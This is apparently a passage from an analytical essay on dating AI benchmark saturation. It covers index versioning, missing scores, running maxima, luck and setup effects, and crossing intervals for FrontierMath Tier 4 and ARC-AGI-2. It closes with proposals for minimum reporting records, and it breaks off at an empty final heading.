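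Scores fell sharply as a result. Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 in August with a score of 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but it scores 51 on version 4.3. GPT-6 Astra reportedly scored 61 on version 4.1.1, and it scores 53 on version 4.3. If the 61 is accurate, Opus 5 led by two points on the older version and trails by two on the newer one, although neither model changed. A chart that took each score from the version current at the time would show frontier scores declining.

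No fixed adjustment can convert one edition into another. Based on Vals AI's scores for the older edition of Terminal-Bench, switching to version 4.0 at a weight of 10% lowers Astra's index score by about 2.8 points (a tenth of the fall from 87.3% to 59.1%). It lowers GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about 4.6 points, because Sol does much worse on the harder tasks.

Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both score 53 on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, but this tie depends on how the index weights its tests. Astra is ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, while Fable 5.1 is ahead on AA-Briefcase and a science coding test. Artificial Analysis considers its index more useful than any other single metric for comparing language models, but acknowledges that it may not apply to every use. By late November, the index had reached version 5.0.2.

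Terminal-Bench marks such breaks more clearly. When the first part of its version number changes, testers must rerun the models. When only the second part changes, they can regrade the stored attempts, and when only the third changes, old scores remain valid. Anyone combining results can therefore tell from the version numbers which scores are comparable.

### Missing scores

Simple averages become misleading when models have scores on different tests. Journal du Net's comparison includes percentage scores for Astra on eight tests where higher is better, but Opus 5.5 has scores on only six of them. On those six, Opus 5.5 averages 60.4% and Astra 58.3%. Averaging every available score puts both models at 60.4%, because Astra did better on average on its two additional tests. Using only the shared tests is fairer, but it leaves out two of Astra's eight scores.

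A fitted index can adjust for the difficulty of the tests a model was run on, but not for the reasons it was not run on others. The public record does not show those reasons, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* points out that a test may not have applied to the model.

The reason scores are missing matters most when a developer publishes only its best results. If a model's scores on 20 equally relevant tests vary around its general level with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best ten will average about 3 points above that level. A ranking that treats the other ten as missing at random will overestimate the model's general level by that amount.

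Other missing scores shift the ranking in different directions. A newly released model may have few scores because outside testers have not tested it yet, and Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four scores. Older models are missing from new benchmarks, and new models from saturated ones, so comparisons across several years depend on the models released in between. An analyst could fill the gaps with plausible low and high values, recalculate the ranking, and see which positions change.

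### What agreement between benchmarks supports

The best argument for ranking models from mixed data is that benchmarks largely agree on the order. For each pair of benchmarks, Epoch AI compared the rankings of the models they share using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for pairs from the same category. This agreement would be hard to explain if setup differences and selective reporting had completely scrambled the scores.

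However, the figure covers a wide range of models. Some of the data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two correctly. Epoch AI warns that long time spans raise the correlations, that some pairs of benchmarks share as few as five models, and that the models were not chosen randomly. The median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and ECI is even weaker evidence, because ECI is calculated from those benchmarks.

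With a rank correlation of 0.73, one benchmark also predicts the order of two models on another much more reliably when their scores are far apart than when they are close. The next table assumes that scores on the two benchmarks follow a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution with that rank correlation, and that scores on the first have a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Gap on the first benchmark | Chance that the second gives the same order |
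|---|---|
| 3 points | 56% |
| 15 points | 79% |
| 30 points | 94% |

When two models are three points apart on one benchmark, a second benchmark ranks them in the same order little more often than chance. When they are 30 points apart, it almost always does. The scores are therefore better evidence for broad tiers, such as one that places Opus 5.5 and Astra together above much weaker models, than for the order of models within a tier.

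Two rankings can be very highly correlated even when many adjacent entries have swapped places. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports finding defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and repairing them for version 2.1. Scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, and the paper calls the ranking stable. If the agents in first and second place had swapped, along with those in third and fourth and so on down to eighteenth, the correlation would have been higher, at 0.984.

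## From a list of scores to a date

A timeline maker turns scores into a saturation date in three steps. The first is to choose a rule, such as 90% accuracy. The second is to build the running maximum, which is the best score that any model has reached up to a given day. The third is to read off the crossing date:

M(t) = highest score dated t or earlier

crossing date = earliest t at which M(t) ≥ c

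In the invented accounting test, the running maximum stays at 96% when model E scores 95%. With the threshold c set at 90%, the crossing date is June 2025.

The running maximum never falls, so a single score that is too high has a lasting effect. If someone copies 69% as 96%, every later maximum is at least 96%, and no correct result can undo the threshold crossing. A score that is too low usually does no harm, because it matters only if it belongs to the record-holder.

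### Which day counts

A score on a tracker has four dates, those of the test, the announcement, the model's release and the tracker's entry. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a tracker page that copies most of its results from Epoch AI's data file, has examples of how far apart these dates can be. Epoch AI started testing GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark on 30 August 2026, and OpenAI launched the model and announced the score on 3 September. A timeline that records only months could put this result in either month.

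The GPT-5 Pro model version dates from 6 October 2025, Epoch AI ran it on the corrected problems on 12 June 2026, and LLM Reference dates the entry 17 October 2026, about a year after the model version. The LLM Reference page also shows a "snapshot trend" of −23.09 points between 22 September and 17 October. This is almost exactly the difference between the average scores of the four models dated 22 September and the three dated 17 October, which include GPT-5 Pro. The apparent decline comes from the order in which the site added models.

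### Between two published scores

The best score on a test rises in jumps, so scores can only show that AI systems reached a threshold between two dates. On the accounting test, the best score was 86% in March 2025 and 91% in June. If nobody overlooked a model, June is the exact date of the first public score above 90%. But an untested model from April might have scored 90%, and model B's developer probably had a version that good some weeks before the launch. The best estimate of when AI systems could first answer 90% of the test is therefore an interval from March to June.

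Some crossings never appear in the record. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* found that once a company's models do well on a benchmark, the company often reports it less or drops it. If every company had dropped the accounting test after model B, the record would end at 91%, and the 95% crossing in February 2026 would be missing. Years later, progress on the test would appear to have stalled at 91%.

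### Luck and setup

The running maximum also picks out lucky scores. Suppose five models all have a true score of 88%, meaning the average they would get over many tests of the same kind, and each takes a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. The standard error of each score is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 198), or 2.3 points. A score of 90% is then 0.87 standard errors above the true value, and each model has about a 19% chance of reaching it. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five does so is

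1 − (1 − 0.19)⁵ ≈ 0.66

The running maximum would therefore show a crossing about two-thirds of the time, although no model has a true score of 90%. The best of the five would score 90.7% on average.

Rounding also affects the chance of a false crossing. A model can't score exactly 90% on 198 questions, because 178 correct answers make 89.9% and 179 make 90.4%. The chance is 62% if the timeline maker requires 179 correct answers and 75% if 89.9% counts as 90%.

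In practice the five models answer the same 198 questions, which lowers the chance of at least one score of 90%. If the questions happen to be easy, all five scores rise together, so there are fewer separate chances for one model to be lucky. The chance drops from 66% to about 48% if the correlation between the errors is 0.5, and to 19% if it is 1, because the five results then amount to a single draw.

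A difference in setup moves the date by an amount that depends on the speed of progress:

shift in date = setup gap / monthly gain of the frontier

If one tester's setup adds 8 points and the best score rises by 2 points a month, that setup makes the score cross the threshold four months earlier. Progress usually slows near the ceiling, and at half a point a month the same 8 points would move the date by 16 months. Dates for thresholds close to 100% are therefore the most sensitive to setup.

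### The FrontierMath Tier 4 series

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from almost unsolved to almost fully solved in 14 months, and its record contains most of these problems. Epoch AI launched it on 11 July 2025 with 50 problems, 48 of them private. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), the best score at launch was about 5%. All models together had solved only three problems, and those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified.

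The next scores come from several testers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 13% for GPT-5 Pro, one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a difference Epoch AI did not consider statistically significant. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports the rise from 19% to 31%. In May 2026, Google DeepMind claimed 48% for one of its own systems, and Tech Jack Solutions points out that it was also Google DeepMind that called this a record. In June, Epoch AI switched to the corrected problem set.

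| Date | Best score | Model | Problem set | Known about the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2025 | About 5% | Not named | Original | Score at launch |
| October 2025 | 13% | GPT-5 Pro | Original | Epoch AI, by hand in the web app and again through the API |
| By January 2026 | 19% | Gemini 3 Pro | Original | Epoch AI; technical failures on 3 of 48 problems counted as wrong answers |
| By 23 January 2026 | 31% | GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | Epoch AI, by hand on the ChatGPT website |
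| Between January and April 2026 | 38% | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | Epoch AI, before the model's release |
| 24 April 2026 | 39.6% | GPT-5.5 Pro | Original | LLM Reference names no tester |
| May 2026 | 48% | Google DeepMind system | Original | Google DeepMind's own claim |
| 12 June 2026 or soon after | About 75% | GPT-5.5 | Corrected | Epoch AI's standard scaffold |
| June or July 2026 | 88% | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | Epoch AI's standard scaffold |
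| 30 August 2026 | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | Epoch AI, medium reasoning effort |
| 29 September 2026 | 100% | GPT-6.1 Sol | Corrected | Epoch AI, maximum reasoning effort |

The test conditions changed even before the correction. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens because models were running out more often, and it reran only a selection of recent, strong models. GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro could search the web or use other features of the ChatGPT app, while models in the usual scaffold had only a tool for running Python code. Technical failures lowered some scores. Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025, but network errors and timeouts affected 8 of its 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally marked these as wrong.

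Chance also affected the score. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in the web app and six through the API, but not the same six. Across the two runs, it solved eight different problems, or 17%. Counting a problem as solved after success in either run would have put the record four points higher in the same month.

#### The crossing intervals

On the corrected set, a model must solve 21 of the 41 private problems to reach 50%, 33 to reach 80% and 37 to reach 90%. The next table gives the interval for each threshold, first using the dates the scores were published and then using the release dates of the models that achieved them.

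| Threshold | Last best score below it | First score above it | Interval by publication | Interval by model release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48%, Google DeepMind, original set | About 75%, GPT-5.5, corrected set | May to June 2026 | October 2025 to May 2026 |
| 80% | About 75%, GPT-5.5 | 88%, Claude Fable 5 | June to July 2026 | April to July 2026 |
| 90% | 88%, Claude Fable 5 | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra | June to 3 September 2026 | June to 3 September 2026 |

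The date of the 50% crossing is the least certain because nobody published a score of 50% on the original set. Google DeepMind's 48% is 23 of 48 problems, one short of half. A straight line from that score to GPT-5.5's 75% would put the crossing within days of Google DeepMind's claim, but much of that rise came from corrections to the problems.

Dating by model release puts the crossing earlier. GPT-5.5 was available by 11 May, when Epoch AI announced its review of the problems, because 量子位 names it as one of two models Epoch AI used to look for errors. GPT-5 Pro scored only 19.5% when Epoch AI reran it on the corrected set, so the crossing came after October 2025. The models released in between don't narrow the interval much. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the original problems. If it solved these again and Epoch AI had removed none of them, it would score at least 44% on the corrected set,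 and up to 73% if it also solved all 12 corrected problems, so it may or may not have reached 50%.

The date of the 90% crossing depends on whether Claude Fable 5 is counted as solving 36 or 37 of the 41 problems. The Decoder reports 88%, which is 36, and 量子位 reports 90.2%, which is 37. The two scores may come from different runs or settings. With 37, Fable 5 was the first model in the record to reach 90%, and the crossing, dated by model release, came no later than July. With 36, the first was Astra in September.

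A timeline based on LLM Reference alone would be very different. The page covers 26 models but has no entries for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. Its best score before Astra is 46.3%, from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max on 4 August. All three thresholds would therefore seem to have been crossed on 30 August 2026, when the best score rose by 51 points. The page also ranks GPT-5.5 Pro's 39.6%, which comes from the original set, among scores from the corrected one.

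Even on the corrected set, the number of problems behind a score can vary. LLM Reference lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 95.0% and GPT-6 Sol at 90.0%. These scores match 38 and 36 correct answers out of 40, but no whole number of correct answers out of 41 gives either one, so Epoch AI probably left one problem unscored in each run. If GPT-6 Sol had failed the missing problem, it would have scored 87.8%, below the 90% threshold.

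#### The verdict of saturation

OpenAI was the first to call the tier saturated, writing in its launch post for Astra that the model "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score". Epoch AI had also called it saturated by 12 September, according to 量子位, after Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved. The problem's author, the mathematician Jay Pantone, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

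Epoch AI based its verdict on the number of problems that any model had ever solved in any attempt, rather than on the running maximum. This cumulative total can be well above the best single score. In October 2025, models had solved nine problems (19%) at least once, while the best model had solved six in one run. The total also rises with the number of attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem each time, 20 attempts give it a 64% chance of at least one success. A benchmark that many people run often will therefore reach a given total sooner than an equally hard one that few people run.

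### Curves through the running maximum

A smooth curve through the scores gives a value for every day, which might help narrow the intervals. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted such curves to the running maxima of five benchmarks. His scores covered 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, and came from technical reports, model cards and outside evaluations. For each benchmark he compared a straight line with two S-shaped curves, the symmetric logistic curve and the Gompertz curve, which levels off more gradually. He chose the one with the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter.

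| Benchmark | Data points | Chosen curve | Fitted upper limit | AIC advantage of the better S-curve over the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | Logistic | 94% | 1.1 |
| GSM8K | 10 | Line | None | −0.8 |
| MATH | 9 | Line | None | −7.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | Gompertz | 104% | 2.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | Logistic | 92% | 12.9 |

The limit of 104% for HumanEval is impossible because scores cannot exceed 100%. The 92% limit for GPQA Diamond was too low, because LMMarketCap has since listed a score of 94.3%. The choice of curve is also fragile with so few data points. On MMLU's seven data points, the usual small-sample correction to the AIC would penalise the S-curves, which have four parameters, by at least 17 more than the line, which has two. This would reverse a choice based on an advantage of 1.1. Krakauer describes rigorous statistical conclusions from his data as provisional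 because the sample is small.

An error in the upper limit matters most for the dates people want. On a simple logistic curve that starts from zero, the score reaches c at

t = t₀ + τ × ln(c / (L − c))

where L is the upper limit, t₀ is the time at which the score is half of L, and τ sets how fast the curve rises. With τ at six months, a 90% threshold and a limit of 92%, the crossing comes 22.8 months after the midpoint. With a limit of 94% it comes after 18.7 months, and with 100% after 13.2. If the limit is 89%, it never comes. The fitted curve therefore adds precision in the middle of the range, where the published scores already bracket the date fairly well, and little near the ceiling.

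The curves also have the faults of a running maximum. A lucky score raises every later point, and the points are not independent because each one depends on all the earlier scores. Krakauer writes that frontier performance on every major benchmark rose monotonically from 2020 to 2025, but a running maximum can only stay level or rise.

### Do benchmarks fall ever faster?

To test the claim that benchmarks saturate ever faster, an analyst needs each benchmark's lifespan, which is the time from its launch to its crossing date. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, one of the larger studies an analyst could cite, sorted 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used into seven types of reasoning. At least one of the three companies' model families had passed 80% on 27 of them. Tests of common sense, mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension were the most likely to be solved,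 while programming and tool use remained comparatively hard.

Of the 25 unsolved benchmarks, 15 came out in 2025 and 8 in 2024, together 92%. The researchers conclude that models rapidly master older benchmarks, but the release years show mainly that models have had less time to solve the newer ones. The same pattern would appear without any acceleration. If every benchmark took exactly two years to reach 80%, then at the end of 2025 all those from 2024 and 2025 would be unsolved and all the older ones solved.

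*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* also says that nearly all benchmarks from before 2025 have been solved, but its own numbers don't support this. Of the benchmarks from that period, ten were unsolved and at most 27 were solved, so at least 27% were still unsolved. The claim fits benchmarks from before 2024 better, because only two of those were unsolved, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, which both test video understanding.

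#### Why the average lifespan shrinks

Many informal estimates average the lifespans of only the benchmarks that have saturated. This biases the average downward, most severely for recent launches. For example, an average taken in January 2026 includes a benchmark launched in January 2025 only if it saturated within a year, and leaves out slower ones launched the same month.

Suppose that three benchmarks come out every January, and that they always take 12, 24 and 36 months to saturate. Nothing is speeding up. Someone who averages the saturated ones in January 2026 gets this result:

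| Launched in January | Saturated by January 2026 | Average lifespan of the saturated ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 of 3 | 24 months |
| 2023 | 3 of 3 | 24 months |
| 2024 | 2 of 3 | 18 months |
| 2025 | 1 of 3 | 12 months |

The average lifespan appears to halve in two years. If the analyst repeated the calculation in January 2028, all four rows would show 24 months.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that these patients survived for at least a certain time, and they call such observations censored. Survival analysis uses them for as long as they last. The most common method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, calculates the share S(t) that survives beyond age t:

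S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) over all ages tᵢ up to t

For benchmarks, dᵢ is the number that saturate at age tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still unsaturated just before tᵢ that the analyst has followed up to that age. The twelve benchmarks in the example give three steps.

| Age | Unsaturated and still followed | Saturate at this age | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 | 4 | 8/12 = 67% |
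| 24 months | 6 | 3 | 67% × 3/6 = 33% |
| 36 months | 2 | 2 | 0% |

The second row starts with six benchmarks because four have saturated and the two slower ones from 2025 have no data beyond 12 months. Those two still count in the first row as evidence that a benchmark can last longer than a year. The method exactly recovers the true pattern, in which a third of the benchmarks saturate at each age and the median lifespan is 24 months. To look for acceleration, the analyst would draw a separate curve for each launch year and compare them at equal ages. In this example, one in three benchmarks from every launch year saturates within 12 months.

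Applying this to the 52 benchmarks would require the launch and crossing dates of each solved benchmark and the date of the last good score for each unsolved one. The totals of 27 and 25 are not enough.

Real benchmarks would also fit the method's assumptions poorly. Kaplan–Meier assumes that a benchmark that is no longer reported had the same chance of crossing 90% later as those still being tracked. If developers drop tests on which their models already do well, a test that disappears at 85% was probably about to cross 90%. Treating it like any other survivor makes lifespans look too long, the opposite of the bias from averaging. The method also needs exact ages, but Tier 4 is known only to have crossed 90% between 11 and 14 months after its launch. Statisticians have extended the estimator to handle such intervals, but the result is less precise.

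Benchmarks also do not saturate independently. Krakauer mainly asked whether a single general factor, which he calls G, can account for most of the differences between models. Among eight benchmarks with enough data, he found positive correlations for all 28 pairs. One strong new model will therefore tend to cross several thresholds at once, and an analyst who counts those crossings as separate evidence of faster progress will overstate the case. The factor may be weakening, since on four benchmarks it explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer notes that four models are too few to confirm the change.

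#### What the evidence supports

Tier 4 appears to have had a short life, but how short depends on whether the analyst counts the original and corrected sets as one benchmark or two. Counted as one, with an 80% threshold, it lasted between 11 and 13 months. Counted as two, the original set is a censored observation of 11 months because no model scored 80% on it, while a model reached 80% on the corrected set within weeks of that set's release. Including a lifespan of a few weeks in an average would suggest that benchmarks are saturating much faster, even though the corrected set mostly contains problems that models had been tested on for a year.

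According to 量子位, the mathematician Terence Tao thought that Tier 3, then the hardest tier, might hold out for several years, and Epoch AI once suggested on its website that some Tier 4 problems could remain unsolved for decades. These forecasts are good evidence that progress was faster than experts expected. They don't show that Tier 4 fell faster than earlier benchmarks of similar difficulty, because they don't measure how long those benchmarks lasted.

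Designers' choices also affect how long a benchmark lasts. At the same pace of progress, a test on which the best model starts at 60% will saturate sooner than one on which it starts at 5%. A fairer comparison would time the same rise in score on each test, for instance from 10% to 80%. It would also include tests on which scores have hardly risen. When Astra saturated Tier 4, it had solved only 2 of the 68 open problems in Epoch AI's newer Erdős set, which an average of saturated benchmarks would leave out.

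The older part of the claim, the fall from decades to a few years that Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, is better supported. Averaging only completed lifespans cannot make an old benchmark appear to have lasted decades, and most of the pre-2024 benchmarks among the 52 passed 80% by 2025. That fall is therefore plausible, even though developers chose which tests to report. The further fall from years to months is based on recently launched benchmarks, and the average still excludes those that are slow to saturate.

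## What a reliable timeline must record

Few published scores come with enough information for someone else to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues measured this problem in the collection behind Evaluation Cards, their public tool for documenting test results. They looked for the temperature and the maximum number of tokens for every test, and also for the harness, the test plan and the limits for agentic tests. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. Even a result with all of them may be impossible to reproduce exactly, because they don't include the hardware or the random seed (the number that makes a program's random choices repeatable).

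Developers' results had the least information. In 180 cases, the collection had scores for the same model and benchmark from both the developer and an outside evaluator. On average, the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained 0.0%. Developers do sometimes publish their settings. Anthropic's launch post for Claude Opus 4.1, for example, gave the token limit for extended thinking. Part of the gap probably exists because a footnote is harder to get into a database than the log of a standard harness, which lists the settings in a fixed format. Whether the developer left out the settings or the database did, someone building a timeline from the database doesn't have them.

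Information about hosting is just as scarce. In Every Eval Ever, the shared database that Batzner and colleagues built, the hosting platform is recorded for only 2% of rows. That share rises to 27% if each of the database's 31 reporting formats counts equally, because the formats that omit the platform supply most of the rows. With the same weighting, only 23% of rows give the temperature.

The benchmarks themselves are thinly documented too. The median benchmark had about three of the 28 fields in Reuel and colleagues' scheme filled in (10.7%). This figure partly reflects gaps in their sources, because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the catalogue they used. Two fields that matter for a timeline were empty for every benchmark. One links to a plan published before the test, and the other states whether the benchmark is maintained, retired or replaced.

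### What each standard would fix

Every Eval Ever addresses the way a score loses its setup as people copy it. Each record describes one run in five blocks:

- the source, including who ran the test and whether the result comes from a log or from a document such as a paper
- the model, and the API provider or local software that ran it
- the settings, such as temperature and number of samples
- the results, with the metric, its range, whether higher or lower is better, and any estimate of uncertainty
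- the individual questions and answers, which are optional

The database records an unknown setting as unknown instead of filling in a default. It also keeps conflicting results side by side, such as the two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B. Once the maintainers accept a record, nobody can change it, and contributors publish corrections and retractions separately. This suits a timeline better than a tracker that overwrites its scores, because readers can still see what the database contained on an earlier date.

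The database's main weakness is that it accepts partial records. Batzner and colleagues allowed them because a strict standard would exclude many existing results. But the database can grow while most of its records lack the settings a timeline needs.

Evaluation Cards makes such gaps visible by combining these records with descriptions of the benchmarks. It gives readers four signals: whether the basic settings are reported, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different setups or parties diverge. It also replaces a bare benchmark name with a full path. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes a result on MATH-500 from Artificial Analysis, measured as accuracy. That would prevent mistakes like comparing Qwen's score on all MATH problems with its score on the hardest level. The signals cannot show whether the information someone entered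 is correct.

A complete record of a run is still misleading if the benchmark has wrong answers. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would state how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests contain, what the owner did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The leaderboard would also give a score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

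For SWE-bench Verified, this would mean one score on all 500 tasks and another on the 418 without known flaws. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the findings of its audits but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders cannot calculate the second score. He wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its own "Expert-SWE (Internal)" but disclosed nothing about the tasks and gave no scores for other companies' models. A timeline should leave out such a benchmark, because nobody outside the company can check when it became saturated.

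Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide at the outset how they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark once the frontier models become statistically indistinguishable. They do not say how many models must be indistinguishable or for how long, so designers who followed the advice would still have to choose a rule. Terminal-Bench's rule for removing saturated tasks is precise enough, but it applies only to individual tasks, not to the whole benchmark.

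The broadest guidance is AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Reuel and colleagues' reference list gives it a different title, about misuse risk. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on 30 January 2026 as an initial public draft, open for comment until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary. In late November, the page of the NIST center responsible for this work, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, did not mention a final version.

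The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for each question as well as totals, and qualify their claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that the draft treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in their own study. A model that scores 90% may fail the same tasks every time or different ones, and evaluators cannot tell which from a single run. For a timeline, repeated runs would also show whether a score just above the threshold was lucky.

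In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, built on the draft in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators. The guide advises evaluators always to mark answers in the same way, but lets them adapt prompts and settings to each model when they want to find out the most it can do, and asks them to document every such change and its effect. It defines a saturated test as one on which performance no longer usefully separates high-scoring models, but sets no threshold that could be used to date saturation.

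| Standard | Problem it addresses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | Missing sources and settings | In use, with over 200,000 results by May |
| Evaluation Cards | Gaps that readers overlook | In use as a public tool |
| Audit trail | Hidden faults in benchmarks | Proposal |
| Retirement procedures | No agreed end to a benchmark's use | Recommendation |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Inconsistent testing and reporting | Voluntary draft |
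| International guide | Inconsistent practice among outside evaluators | Published, voluntary |

### A minimum record for one entry

These standards document scores and benchmarks, but none specifies how to record a saturation date. A timeline entry needs at least eight pieces of information besides the benchmark and model names.

1. **Rule:** the threshold, the kinds of system and score that count, and the day the timeline maker fixed all this. Someone who chooses the threshold after seeing the scores can choose the date too.
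2. **Edition:** the version of the benchmark, the set of tasks and their number.
3. **Effective ceiling:** the best available estimate and the evidence for it, or "unknown".
4. **Setup:** the effort level, tools, scaffold, token limit, number of attempts and API provider, with unknown settings marked as such.
5. **Evaluator:** who ran the test and where they first published the result.
6. **Uncertainty:** the standard error and the number of runs.
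7. **Crossing interval:** the last best score below the threshold and the first one that meets it, with their dates.
8. **Revisions:** every later change to the entry, with its date and reason.

A timeline needs both the first item, the rule, and the last, the revision log. A timeline maker who can revise entries without logging the changes can quietly change the rule, and a log is of little use if nobody wrote down the original rule.

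### The record for ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. It is a good test of the minimum record because ARC Prize verifies some scores, companies publish their own, and trackers mix the two.

| Published | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 84.6% | Verified by ARC Prize |
| 23 April 2026 | 85.0% | Sources disagree |
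| July 2026 | 92.5% | Verified by ARC Prize |
| September 2026 | 95.0% | OpenAI's own figure |

The 84.6% score belongs to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The next strong result, in March, was GPT-5.4 Pro's 83.3%, according to ARC Prize data cited in AIGazine's *GPT-5.4 Models Lead ARC-AGI-2 Performance Rankings*. Among single models, the only known score above 84.6% before July is therefore the 85.0% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

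The source of that score is unclear. There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2* labels it "Self-reported", but the label is weak evidence because the site also applies it to GPT-5.4 Pro's 83.3%, which AIGazine attributes to ARC Prize. AI Stats lists what appears to be the same 85% as "Verified", but that word is ambiguous because some sites call the benchmark itself "ARC-AGI-2 Verified".

For single models, this dispute determines whether the 85% and 90% rules give different answers.

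| Rule | Scores accepted | Last best score below | First score that meets the rule | Crossing interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Including GPT-5.5's | 84.6% | 85.0% | February to 23 April 2026 |
| 85% | Only those clearly verified | 84.6% | 92.5% | February to July 2026 |
| 90% | Including GPT-5.5's | 85.0% | 92.5% | 23 April to July 2026 |
| 90% | Only those clearly verified | 84.6% | 92.5% | February to July 2026 |

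The two intervals meet on 23 April without overlapping if GPT-5.5's score is included, but they are identical if it is left out, because the verified record then passes both thresholds in one step. A 95% rule would depend on OpenAI's own figure, which is exactly 95%. Anyone who overlooked the July result and treated that figure as the first above 90% would extend the 90% interval to September.

ARC Prize uses 120 evaluation tasks in its competition, and the leading models' scores are consistent with a test of that size. A score of 85.0% is 102 tasks, 92.5% is 111 and 95.0% is 114. A score of 84.6% is 101.5 tasks, only half a task below 85.0%, presumably because a model can earn partial credit. With 120 tasks, a score of 85.0% has a standard error of 3.3 points, so the 85% crossing in April could easily be due to chance. The July score is 2.5 points above 90% and has a standard error of 2.4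 points, which is better evidence of a crossing but still not conclusive.

The effective ceiling is easier to establish here than for most benchmarks. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two people solved every one. Wrong answer keys are therefore unlikely to keep a model below 90%. A single person might still fail some tasks. On the private tasks of the earlier ARC-AGI-1, two testers scored 97% and 98% individually, and together they solved every task.

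The entry must also state which systems count. IntuitionLabs lists 95.1% for Imbue's system, which combines Gemini 3.1 with the company's own software, and 97.9% for one from Confluence Lab. It does not say which tasks Imbue's system solved. If Imbue's score is from a comparable test, the 90% crossing could date from as early as 19 February 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, under a rule that accepts such systems. ARC Prize's leaderboard also shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so it could miss a crossing by a more expensive one.

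A 90% entry restricted to single models would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | First single model with a verified score of at least 90%; fixed in late 2026, after the scores were known |
| Edition | ARC-AGI-2, the tasks ARC Prize uses for verified scores; probably 120 |
| Effective ceiling | Close to 100%, since at least two people solved every task |
| Setup | ARC Prize's test, at the effort level listed with the score; token limit and provider unknown |
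| Evaluator | ARC Prize |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of 2.4 points on the July score; number of runs unknown |
| Crossing interval | February to July 2026, or from 23 April if ARC Prize verified GPT-5.5's score |
| Revisions | None yet |

The record also helps to catch errors on trackers. AI Stats lists OpenAI's o1-mini at 80% on 12 September 2024, six months before ARC-AGI-2 came out. A program that applied an 80% saturation threshold to this table would record the benchmark as saturated before its release. The site also copies GPT-5.4's 73.3% to GPT-5 Pro as an "inferred family alias", which moves the score back seven months. By contrast, AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI-2 Verified* (2026) ranked GPT-5.4 first with 8.7% on 1 December 2026, which makes the benchmark look almost unsolved. Each of these rows would fail the minimum record because it lacks a credible evaluator or date.

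### What the record would cost

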